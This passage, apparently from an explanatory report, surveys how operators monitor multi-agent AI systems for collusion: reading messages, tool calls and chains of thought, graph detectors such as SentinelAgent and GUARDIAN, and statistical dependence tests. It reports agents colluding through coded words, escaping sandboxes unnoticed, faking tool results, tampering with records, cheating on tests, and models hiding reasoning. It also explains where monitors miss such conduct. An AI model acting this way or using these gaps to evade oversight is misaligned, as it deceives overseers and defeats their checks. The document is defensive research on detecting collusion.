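Public messages are the easiest text to collect, but they are also where colluders can most easily avoid writing anything suspicious. The experiments in *Who Else Is In?* (2026) showed agents finding partners through vague hints in ordinary discussion. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. A hint that one agent recognises may be too weak to justify an alarm.

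Private prompts can be conclusive evidence of collusion, for example if a reviewer's instructions include "approve coder A's changes without running the tests". Research benchmarks often withhold these prompts from the monitor. In NARCBench, the collusion benchmark that Rose and colleagues built, the text monitor gets only the public channel, while the colluders also have private instructions and a private channel. An operator who records model calls at the gateway has all of this text, so low scores for text monitors on such benchmarks understate what an observer inside the system could catch.

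However, agents can collude without an instruction from a person. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the July incident at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' original prompts set hacking exercises, and requests from other agents arrived later. Later prompts are therefore worth reading too, because they contain whatever the other agents sent.

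Tool arguments record what an agent asked for, even if it told other agents something different. B's message mentions test results, but its tool call names the whole temporary folder. A filter on tool calls would still miss some leaks. In Raghav's development runs with one model, 44% of the leaks were in the agent's plain reply at the end of its turn.

Actions can also be hard to interpret without the reasoning behind them. In AISI tests described in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a monitor read only the actions of models trying to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor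 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Chain of thought can reveal the missing purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures part of this difference, using questions that came with a misleading hint. A monitor that read only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

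Those were quiz questions, but the OpenAI incident offers evidence from agents that actually coordinated. Their reasoning was often blunt. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Many of the agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that agents planned to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that could read that reasoning would have found plenty to flag.

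### Whether models will keep reasoning openly

This evidence depends on how models write out their reasoning, which training can change. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intent. A few months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended monitoring models' reasoning but warned that this method might be fragile.

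Monitoring a model's reasoning would work less well if the model could solve hard problems without writing anything down, or could control what it writes and leave out anything incriminating. Such control still seemed a long way off in March 2026, when OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had linked better base models and some architecture changes to more unwritten reasoning. It had also linked reinforcement learning and model-generated training data to more control over what models write. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

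AISI's tests point the same way. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Newer models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it isn't known how often models do it unprompted. The older limit may already have been high enough for collusion, since a code as simple as "Thanks!" probably takes much less than six minutes' thought.

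The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody has yet shown that this would work in a frontier model under commercial pressure to reason briefly.

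Access to the reasoning is a more immediate limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets customers choose between the raw reasoning, a summary and a bare signature, while OpenAI returns only summaries. Google shows the reasoning in its console but returns only a signature to software. An operator's monitor may therefore have to work from a summary written by another model, which could easily omit a passing remark about another agent.

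### Sorting 1.2 million entries

Wijk and colleagues had to apply these methods to far more text than three people could read. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

The analysis began with plain text patterns. Most entries were fragments of files, so software grouped the fragments and tried to decode them, which reduced more than a million entries to about 5,900 files. Other patterns sorted messages by their opening words, such as "zzASK" for a question and "zzHOLD" for a request to wait. Together, these steps produced the total of over 70,000 messages and files and left about 7% of the entries uncategorised.

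GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched the transcripts in twelve sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, tampering with transcripts or helping other agents at no benefit to the agent's own task. It went through every stretch of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. AI agents running on the same model then read the top-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote reports.

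Messages made little sense without their context, so the investigators also had Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. They matched the written messages to the read ones to build a partial merged history. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted these messages by project. Terra was poor at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the test's scorer, so the investigators combined the two categories.

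The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators think a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that agents had faked tool call results. A later sweep for tampering found 96 transcripts with faked results but missed an agent known to have faked them. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that Sol misled them on purpose.

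To check the data, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent try to identify who posted each one. It traced 93 to the exact tool call and another six to an agent, and failed on one. They tested their reconstructed timestamps by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones, and the median error was 12 seconds. These checks show that the records were nearly complete and mostly in order, but not that the analysis agents interpreted them correctly. To check that, the investigators read selected passages themselves, but the AI-written analysis ran to over a thousand pages and they had to take much of it on trust.

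The work used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI supplied the credits free. It produced a detailed reconstruction of a single incident, but few operators could afford to spend that much on routine monitoring.

### Reading everything, a sample or a subset

Routine monitoring can be much cheaper. Suppose the billing team does 10,000 tasks a month, each task has 30 model calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the merged history. The monitor's model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and each verdict takes 100 tokens. Suppose also that 20 of the tasks involve collusion, and that the monitor flags 80% of the collusive tasks it reads and 5% of the others.

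| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Model cost | Expected catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history so far, again at every call | 4.65 billion | $9,600 | 16 | 499 |
| Every task, once at the end | 300 million | $610 | 16 | 499 |
| A random 5% of tasks, once at the end | 15 million | $31 | 0.8 | 25 |
| A filtered 10% of tasks, once at the end | 30 million | $61 | 11 | 49 |

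Rereading at every call costs almost 16 times as much as reading once, but it allows the alarm to come while the task is still running. Reading only the new text at each call would cost $900, but this single-message scope misses the coders' leak.

Reviewing the alarms may well cost more than running the model. If a person needs ten minutes for each of the 515 alarms in the second row, reviewing them takes 86 hours a month. Operators with more traffic need far lower alarm rates. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of runs, and that many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but its recall on cases that nobody noticed is unknown.

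Checking a random sample of tasks will usually miss a single act of collusion, but it is likely to catch agents that collude repeatedly. If a monitor reads 5% of tasks and detects 80% of the collusive tasks it reads, each collusive task has a 4% chance of detection. If the same two agents collude in 100 tasks, and the detections are independent, the chance of catching them at least once is $1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 98\%$.

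The filtered row is for a hypothetical simple rule, such as "the reviewer approved without running the tests", that selects 1,000 tasks, including 14 of the 20 collusive ones. Spending more on the monitor can't help it catch the other six, because it never reads them. Wijk and colleagues had this problem with the first transcripts they received, about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they took 100 random messages from the message board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an author in the selected transcripts. OpenAI later traced six. A broader search for any transcript that mentioned the board brought in most of the missing agents.

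## Patterns in who interacts with whom

Agents that hide a signal in an innocent-looking word like "Thanks!" still have to pass that word to each other, so records of who contacted whom, when and how often can help reveal coordination that the text conceals. An interaction graph organises these records as a network in which the nodes are agents and the links are their messages, delegations and shared resources. Many graphs also include tools and files as nodes, since agents can affect each other through them.

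### From a trace to a graph

The software goes through a trace and adds a link for each step that connects two nodes. The seven spans in which coder B reports a failed test and coder A edits `export.py` produce four links:

| From | To | Kind of link | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Coder B | Delegation | 10:02:10 | Spans 1 and 2 |
| Coder B | Test program | Tool call | 10:04:05 | Span 3 |
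| Coder B | Coder A | Message | 10:04:21 | Spans 4 and 5 |
| Coder A | `export.py` | File write | 10:04:40 | Span 7 |

Span 6, a model call, stays inside coder A's node. Files can also connect agents. Coder A left the reviewer a note in `build-notes.txt`, so the graph contains a path from A through that file to the reviewer.

The monitor then computes features, measurements attached to nodes and links. Message frequency is the number of messages from one agent to another per task or per hour. Response time is the gap between receiving something and acting on it, which was 18 seconds for coder A. To compare texts, the monitor uses a small language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

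These numbers mean little without a baseline for comparison. Forty messages between the coders may be routine when they share a file, and a coordinator has the most links in nearly every run because its job is to coordinate. In Murtuza's analysis of the German wiki that agents used as a message board, the hub was the wiki's front page, which the agents defaced and a moderator restored at least nine times. The page dominated the network statistics until Murtuza excluded it from the analyses it distorted.

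Mismatched names can also remove links without causing an error, and the resulting graph looks the same as one of agents that rarely interact. In the wiki data, deletions listed a page by its title alone, while edits added a prefix, so Murtuza's first attempt matched none of the 5,217 deletions to an edited page. Correcting the names matched 3,969 of them.

### Checking a run against permitted routes

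*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares what agents do with a graph of every interaction they are permitted. The software builds this graph before deployment from the agents' instructions and tool lists. A language model then proposes normal routes through the graph and routes that an attacker might use, and security staff correct the proposals. He, Wu and colleagues expect that the simpler method of flagging everything outside the normal routes would cause too many false alarms.

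During a run, the software turns the trace into a second graph, with time stamps and message text on the links. Existing safety models classify nodes and links as normal or abnormal based on the text. The software also searches for known attack routes. It rechecks any it finds with a stricter setting, and refers the case to a person if the text still looks normal. It outputs the labels and a suspicious route, but no overall numerical score.

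He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system with an orchestrator and several specialist agents. The attacks were instructions planted in emails and in a file. SentinelAgent detected both attack scenarios in the email assistant and traced the one in Magentic-One. These are case studies without detection or false-alarm rates, and the researchers didn't measure the overhead, which they warn could be considerable in large systems. They say their framework can identify collusion, but their tests contained no colluding agents.

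In the email test, malicious emails took the same route as ordinary mail, from the classifier to the responder to the sending tool. SentinelAgent could tell the two apart only by reading the text and the tool arguments.

### Flagging what a model cannot rebuild

A monitor can also learn the normal pattern from examples. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) does this for agents that answer the same question over several rounds. Its graph has one node per agent per round, with a link wherever an agent reads another's previous answer. Each node stores an embedding of the agent's answer in that round.

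A neural network compresses the graph into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. The compression should preserve common patterns and lose unusual ones. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind the whole family of methods: the distance between the original graph and its rebuilt version indicates how abnormal the graph is. If $x_i$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s answer, $\hat{x}_i$ its rebuilt version and $n$ the number of agents, the error on the text is

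$$L_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2.$$

A second error, $L_{\text{links}}$, measures how much the rebuilt links differ from the real ones. Training minimises $\alpha L_{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{links}}$ together with a term that rewards compression. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the text counts relative to the links.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If the network rebuilds one agent's embedding of (0.9, 0.2) as (0.8, 0.3), the squared error is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. If it rebuilds another agent's embedding of (0.1, 0.9) as (0.6, 0.4), the error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, so the second agent looks far more abnormal. GUARDIAN ranks the agents by a score based on such errors, removes the highest-scoring agent and lets the rest continue.

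Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on 100 questions from each of four collections, mostly with four agents. They introduced three kinds of fault: invented facts that spread between agents, an agent instructed to mislead the others, and messages altered in transit. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the detection rate was between 67% and 95%, depending on the fault and the questions. This rate is the share of rounds in which GUARDIAN flagged a faulty agent, weighted toward earlier rounds. Between 8% and 31% of its flags were for agents that had done nothing wrong. Neither figure is recall, so neither shows how many faulty agents GUARDIAN missed.

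Removing agents also saves model calls, which can save more time than the detector adds. In tests where Zhou and colleagues altered messages, the average time per question fell from 29 to 19 seconds on general-knowledge questions but rose from 40 to 45 seconds on mathematics. On mathematics with invented facts, the group's accuracy under GUARDIAN dropped from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven, though this still beat the 37.2% of seven agents without it.

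These tests provide little evidence about collusion, and some features of the design would make collusion hard to catch. In the main tests, every agent read every other agent's answers, so they all had the same pattern of links and GUARDIAN had to rely mostly on the text. GUARDIAN also learns from the earlier rounds of a discussion, so it may treat collusion present from the start as normal. If three out of four agents have agreed on a false answer, the honest agent is the outlier.

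### Anomalies in the event log

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rebuilding idea without a graph. Its detector takes as input a run's sequence of events, such as an agent starting, a model call, a tool call or an error. One network rebuilds 35 measurements of each agent's execution, including its duration, its token counts and how often it repeated an action. None of these measurements records who contacted whom. A second network rebuilds embeddings of the model's outputs, and a third combines the compressed versions from the first two. The detector raises an alarm when a run's rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

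Solomon and colleagues trained a detector for each of seven applications on over 2,000 normal runs, and tested it on 200 runs, half of them faulty. The combined detector had these results on five kinds of fault, with GPT-4o mini running the agents:

| Fault | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| Instructions injected into the user's request | 84% | 24% |
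| Instructions injected through a web page | 94% | 6% |
| False entries in the agents' database | 61% | 65% |

The injected web page sent agents into long loops, which show up clearly in the measurements. On the false database entries, the combined detector flagged normal runs more often than faulty ones, while the text network alone caught 71% of faulty runs with a 28% false-alarm rate. The combined detector's average false-alarm rate was 27%, which would mean about 260 false alarms on the billing team's 980 innocent runs in the earlier example.

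A decision takes 0.057 seconds on average, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model judge that Solomon and colleagues tested. A language model then reviews the flagged runs and dismisses some of them, a step that reduced false alarms by about 60% but requires additional model calls. A second language model traces the fault to the agent that first introduced it. It can name only one agent, so even a correct answer would identify just one member of a colluding pair.

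None of the faults in these tests was collusion, and later graph detectors also look mainly for malicious agents that mislead the others. *BlindGuard* (2025) searches for these agents without labelled attacks and then cuts their links. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its method with BlindGuard and five similar ones. One student project at the University of Massachusetts, *Collusion Detection in Multi Agent Systems* by Ahamed, Karanja and colleagues, does aim at collusion directly. It gives a language model four features: variation in response time, message frequency, unequal contributions and how often agents disagree. The team is testing it in *Colosseum*'s simulated environment and has not yet reported results.

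### Counting how often an agent picks the same reviewer

A much simpler test looks for a specific sign of collusion. Suppose the operator of the billing team now has 50 coding agents and five reviewers. Each coding agent submits 20 changes and picks a reviewer for each. If the choice were random, each reviewer would get four of them on average. One agent picks the same reviewer 12 times. The chance of 12 or more is

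$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{20-k} \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. However, 50 agents and five reviewers make 250 pairs, and the operator would have noticed a high count in any of them.

| A reviewer gets at least | Chance for one pair | False alarms expected among 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 changes | 1 in 31 | 8 |
| 10 of 20 changes | 1 in 390 | 0.65 |
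| 12 of 20 changes | 1 in 9,800 | 0.025 |

A count of eight would look significant by the usual 5% standard, but random choice produces about eight pairs with counts that high. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the operator can divide 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, for each pair. The count of 12 meets this limit, but 11 would not. If the operator runs the test on new data every week, however, random choice has about a 73% chance of producing at least one count of 12 during the year.

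Passing the test means only that the agent probably didn't choose the reviewer at random, and agents have good reasons not to. Suppose 12 of the agent's 20 changes concerned tax rules, the reviewer specialises in tax, and other agents send this reviewer 80% of their tax changes and 5% of everything else. The reviewer would then be expected to receive $12 \times 0.8 + 8 \times 0.05 = 10$ of the agent's changes, and the chance of receiving 12 or more is roughly one in six, so the pairing no longer looks suspicious.

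This correction can fail if several agents favour the reviewer because it approves their work without reading it, since their choices raise the norm and hide the problem. The operator would do better to take the norm from agents and periods it has already checked, and to examine what happened in the reviews.

Za, Panos and colleagues reported a preference of this kind in their 2025 workshop paper *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*. They tested seven models in simulated code reviews that gave agents an incentive to get flawed code approved but very little help in coordinating. Each simulation ran for ten rounds, and the team used 90 random starting points. Six of the models took up the incentive in 35–76% of their attempts, while GPT-5 largely refused. Agents that submitted flawed code asked like-minded agents for reviews 29–39% of the time, depending on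 the model, compared with 20% under random choice.

Za and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of selective coordination, though an agent that had noticed which reviewers approved its code might make the same choices. They knew which agents were like-minded, so they could pool many choices into one comparison. An operator who doesn't know this has to test every pair. In the 250-pair example, an agent that chose its partner 38.5% of the time, the top of the range, would have only about a 4% chance of choosing it at least 12 times out of 20. The operator would need a little over 100 choices per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and about 400 to detect one at the bottom of the range.

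### Groups that look close for honest reasons

The specialist problem gets harder when a monitor looks for whole groups. Some researchers have manipulated scientific conferences by arranging to review each other's papers. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, so members of a ring bid on each other's work, and their bids form a dense cluster in a graph. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) added artificial rings to two sets of bids and ran established fraud detectors on them.

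When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group named by the best detector had an average overlap of only 31% with the ring. Overlap is the number of people the two groups share, divided by the number of distinct people across both. A detector that names ten people and gets five right scores $5/15$, or 33%. Detection is difficult because honest reviewers in the same field also bid on each other's papers and form dense clusters. Colluders could be assigned up to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset, and 24% in the other, without any detector finding them. Jecmen and colleagues recommend adding data such as how similar a paper is to the reviewer's own work, to help separate specialists from colluders. The operator of a team of software agents also has to work out what an honest cluster looks like, although agents differ from human academics.

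Timing is another kind of evidence, but it can easily mislead, as Murtuza's analysis of the wiki shows. Murtuza tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page close together in time. The test counts pairs of edits made to the same page by different agents within a set period. It then shuffles the agents' names across the edits many times and recounts each time. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled counts, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

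The first version of the test appeared to show strong evidence of coordination, with a probability of about 0.0005, but only because the software had already removed pairs of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted as coordination, and no shuffle could score higher. When Murtuza selected the pairs without using the agents' names, the test showed the opposite pattern, with edits by the same agent clustering together.

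Yet these agents were coordinating openly. Murtuza searched for words the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found relay messages in 4,320 edits, 31.6% of those analysed. The timing test was correct but missed coordination that was obvious in the text, so an operator shouldn't treat an unremarkable graph as evidence that agents are working independently.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

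Behaviour can also spread along the links of a graph without any agreement between agents. Vaid studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 4% of agents cheated after seeing only honest work, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

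Vaid ran an experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether that code had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share stayed at 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

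Copying the planted agent doesn't explain all of the cheating. Each network had 191 agents that weren't planted, and 11% of them, or about 21, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Only six agents could read the planted agent's code, so most of the 21 must have thought of cheating themselves or copied another agent that had. In a follow-up, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty, so seeing teammates fail may be enough to prompt cheating.

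The rates also depend on the task and the model. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The network agents all ran on one OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Both agents have to take part in an agreement. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether agents keep colluding after the incentive has gone. To find agreements, it uses a language model to search transcripts for two agents promising to approve each other's work, or for one proposing a rule and the other explicitly accepting it. In Vaid's networks, an agent that copied a cheat made no promise, and the agent that wrote the code didn't need to know that another agent had read it.

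Agreement and copying should leave different patterns in a graph. An agreement tends to produce messages in both directions before the joint act, often between the same few agents each time. Copying produces one-way links from earlier cheaters to later ones and can reach agents that have never exchanged a message. These patterns are only a rough guide, because colluders can also use one-way links. For example, the reviewer accepted the bargain in `build-notes.txt` without writing anything back.

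To detect the spread of cheating, a monitor must identify which agents cheated and how they are linked. Vaid fixed the links in advance, so a graph that recorded only who could read whose code would look the same whether cheating spread or died out. If the monitor also checked each submission, it could compare cheating rates among agents with and without a cheating neighbour, and follow the links back to the earliest cheat. It could also shuffle the cheater labels among agents working on the same problem to test whether cheaters are neighbours more often than expected by chance. If all agents read one shared record, as in Vaid's smaller teams, every agent is a neighbour of every other, and the monitor has to rely on the order in which they opened the record and cheated.

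## Statistical tests on what agents choose

Colluding agents can keep incriminating words out of their messages and may have legitimate reasons to communicate, but they still have to act on what they arranged. A colluding code reviewer has to approve the bad code, and a seller in a cartel has to charge the high price. Economists who investigate cartels often have records of prices but not of conversations, so they have developed tests that need only a record of what each party chose and under what circumstances. An operator can apply the same tests to agents' approvals, bids or task claims.

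### Two tests from road repair

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, looked for rigged bids on contracts to seal roads with oil and gravel in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each firm submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bid wins. A firm's costs depend partly on public information $z$, such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has taken on, and partly on information that only the firm has.

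Competing firms know only $z$ and their own private costs. Once $z$ is accounted for, one firm's bid should therefore carry no information about another's. This property is conditional independence. If $b_i$ is firm $i$'s bid and $G$ stands for a probability distribution, it means that

$$G(b_1, \dots, b_N; z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} G_i(b_i; z).$$

A cartel can easily break this rule. The members chosen to lose often submit phony bids to make the auction look competitive, and they have to take the winner's bid into account when setting them.

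The other property, exchangeability, means that costs alone determine how a firm bids. If two firms swapped costs, they would swap bidding behaviour too:

$$G_1(b; z_1, z_2) = G_2(b; z_2, z_1).$$

A firm that bids less aggressively whenever one particular rival is in the auction violates exchangeability.

To test both properties, Bajari and Ye fitted a regression to 450 bids from 138 auctions. The regression predicts a firm's bid from its own costs and its rivals' costs, and leaves a residual, the part of the bid that the costs don't explain. Under conditional independence, two firms' residuals should be uncorrelated. Under exchangeability, the regression should give both firms the same coefficients, so that an extra 100 miles raises both firms' bids by the same amount.

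Firms 2 and 4 met in $n = 67$ auctions, and the correlation of their residuals was $r = -0.52$. The test statistic is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right)\sqrt{n-3} \approx -4.66,$$

and chance alone would put it outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The negative sign fits phony bidding, in which one firm bids high so that the other can win. A monitor that looks only for agents making the same choice would miss this kind of arrangement.

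Of the 23 pairs of firms tested, four failed the independence test, when chance alone would produce about one. Three of those pairs had rarely bid against each other, which left only firms 2 and 4 as a concern. Firms 2 and 5 failed the exchangeability test, and their owners had been punished for rigging bids in the 1980s. Even so, both pairs were probably competing. Bajari and Ye compared models of competition and collusion, using industry experts' estimates of normal profit margins, and found that the probability of competition was close to 1. Collusion would have implied margins far higher than the experts thought plausible.

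An early version of the regression raised many more false alarms because it left out the share of each firm's work done in the state concerned. Contractors who saw the pattern immediately suggested that the regression was missing firms' familiarity with state rules. The tests can also miss real cartels. If every firm works out its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount, the bids are still independent given $z$ and still respond to costs in the same way, so the cartel passes both tests. If costs never vary between auctions, it is usually impossible to tell competition from collusion using the bids alone.

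For the billing team, the independence test would check whether coder A's skipped tests still coincide with the reviewer's unchecked approvals outside the hours when the test server was down. The exchangeability test would check whether the reviewer treats a 200-line change the same way whichever coder wrote it.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Correlation suits numbers such as bids, but agents often choose between categories, such as approving or rejecting a change. Mutual information measures dependence of any form. If $X$ and $Y$ are two agents' choices, it is

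$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the pair of choices occurs and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is how often it would occur if the agents chose independently. The result is the number of bits by which knowing one agent's choice reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is zero if the choices are independent. If two agents each pick between two equally common options and always match, it is one bit.

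Suppose two agents set a high or low price in each of 100 rounds. Both choose high in 40 rounds and both choose low in 40. In the other 20 they split, with each agent the high one in ten. Each agent therefore prices high half the time, and independent choices would put 25 rounds in each of the four combinations. The mutual information is

$$I = 2 \times 0.4 \log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

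The measured dependence between two agents is rarely exactly zero, even when they choose independently. Over 100 rounds, independent agents of this kind would average about 0.007 bits and exceed 0.028 bits about 5% of the time. The dependence between these two agents is ten times the 0.028-bit threshold, so it is almost certainly real.

It may still be innocent. Suppose both agents can see a public signal of whether demand is high or low, each is equally common, and each agent independently follows the signal with probability $q$. They match when both follow it or both ignore it, so to match in 80% of rounds they need

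$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.8, \qquad q \approx 0.89.$$

Here is how the 100 rounds could then divide:

| | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 39 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Low demand | 1 | 5 | 5 | 39 |
| All rounds | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The bottom row is the suspicious record from before. But in the high-demand rounds, each agent prices high 88% of the time, and independent choices would make them both do so in $50 \times 0.88 \times 0.88 \approx 39$ rounds, exactly as in the table. The right measure is conditional mutual information, which computes the dependence separately for each value of the signal $Z$ and averages the results:

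$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_{x,y} p(x,y \mid z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}.$$

The conditional mutual information for this table is 0.002 bits, well within the range expected by chance, and it would be zero at the exact value of $q$. If the agents had instead matched in the 40–40–20 pattern under both high and low demand, it would still be 0.28 bits, and the demand signal would explain none of the matching.

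### Accounting for what agents share

A test for dependence between agents' choices must control for everything the agents may legitimately respond to. Demand signals, server outages and deadlines are fairly easy to record. A shared model is harder to account for because it affects every choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when the company started 30 agents on the same model and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their first code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Among people, 18 identical names would be strong evidence that someone had passed the name around, but agents on the same model may choose the same name independently.

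An operator can measure the effect of a shared model by giving copies of it the same tasks and background, running them without contact, and counting how often their choices match. Only matches beyond this baseline need another explanation.

Conditioning can also remove real evidence. If the two sellers had agreed to price high whenever demand was high, their record could look exactly like the table. Conditioning would also hide collusion if the agents used the timestamp of a shared file as their signal and the monitor treated the timestamp as an innocent common cause. The operator can't determine from the data which influences are legitimate, and has to decide this before running the test.

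*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes sellers who coordinate only which prices occur together, so each seller's prices look competitive on their own. The 100-round example works the same way, since each agent prices high half the time whether or not they collude. A test based only on price levels flags such colluders no more often than honest sellers, so with a 5% false-alarm rate it catches 5% of them. A test for dependence between sellers' prices could do better, but the paper measured background dependence in a real auction at 20 to 32 times the threshold for sampling noise. It concludes that when lawful shared infrastructure and conspiracy leave the same trace, investigators should ask how many independent decision-makers the market contains. The same question makes sense for a team of agents in which one model writes, tests and approves the code.

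### Regret in a team with a known goal

When a single operator can score how well its team met a common goal, a monitor can also measure what the agents' choices cost the team. *Colosseum* does this with regret, the loss against the best joint outcome. If $F(x)$ is the team's score for a set of choices $x$, and $x^*$ is the best set, the overall regret is

$$\Delta = F(x^*) - F(x).$$

In one of its test settings, six agents divide up software tickets. The score rises with completed tickets and high priorities, and falls when agents are poorly matched to tickets or two agents claim the same ticket. There are few enough combinations that a program can try them all to find the best one, $x^*$. If $x^*$ scores 100 and the team scores 88, the team's regret is 12.

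Incompetent teams have regret too, so *Colosseum* also measures who bears the loss. An agent's own regret $\delta_i$ is the extra credit it could have earned by changing only its own choice. For a suspected group $S$, the coalition advantage is the average regret of everyone else minus the average regret of the group:

$$A = \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin S} \delta_i - \operatorname{mean}_{i \in S} \delta_i.$$

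Suppose two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3, and their two teammates have regrets of 8 and 6. The suspects average 2 and their teammates average 7, so the advantage is 5. The suspects did well, while their teammates had only poor options left.

This second measure matters because colluders can take more for themselves without lowering the total. In a simulated hospital system, *Colosseum* told some agents to maximise their own group's reward while keeping the overall score unchanged. When the group included the agent that distributed supplies, the team's regret stayed in the range of honest teams, but the group usually gained an advantage. Groups of only hospital departments often failed because they controlled too little. An operator with limited capacity for monitoring should probably start with the agents that allocate shared resources.

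However, a monitor needs a suspected group of agents before it can calculate the advantage. Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form over a million. Testing them all makes false alarms even harder to control than testing every pair. The method also needs a complete scoring rule, which exists for allocating tickets but not for a task like "fix the billing program". In real software work, the damage may also appear months later, and *Colosseum* leaves out such delayed effects.

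### Agents that plan but do not act

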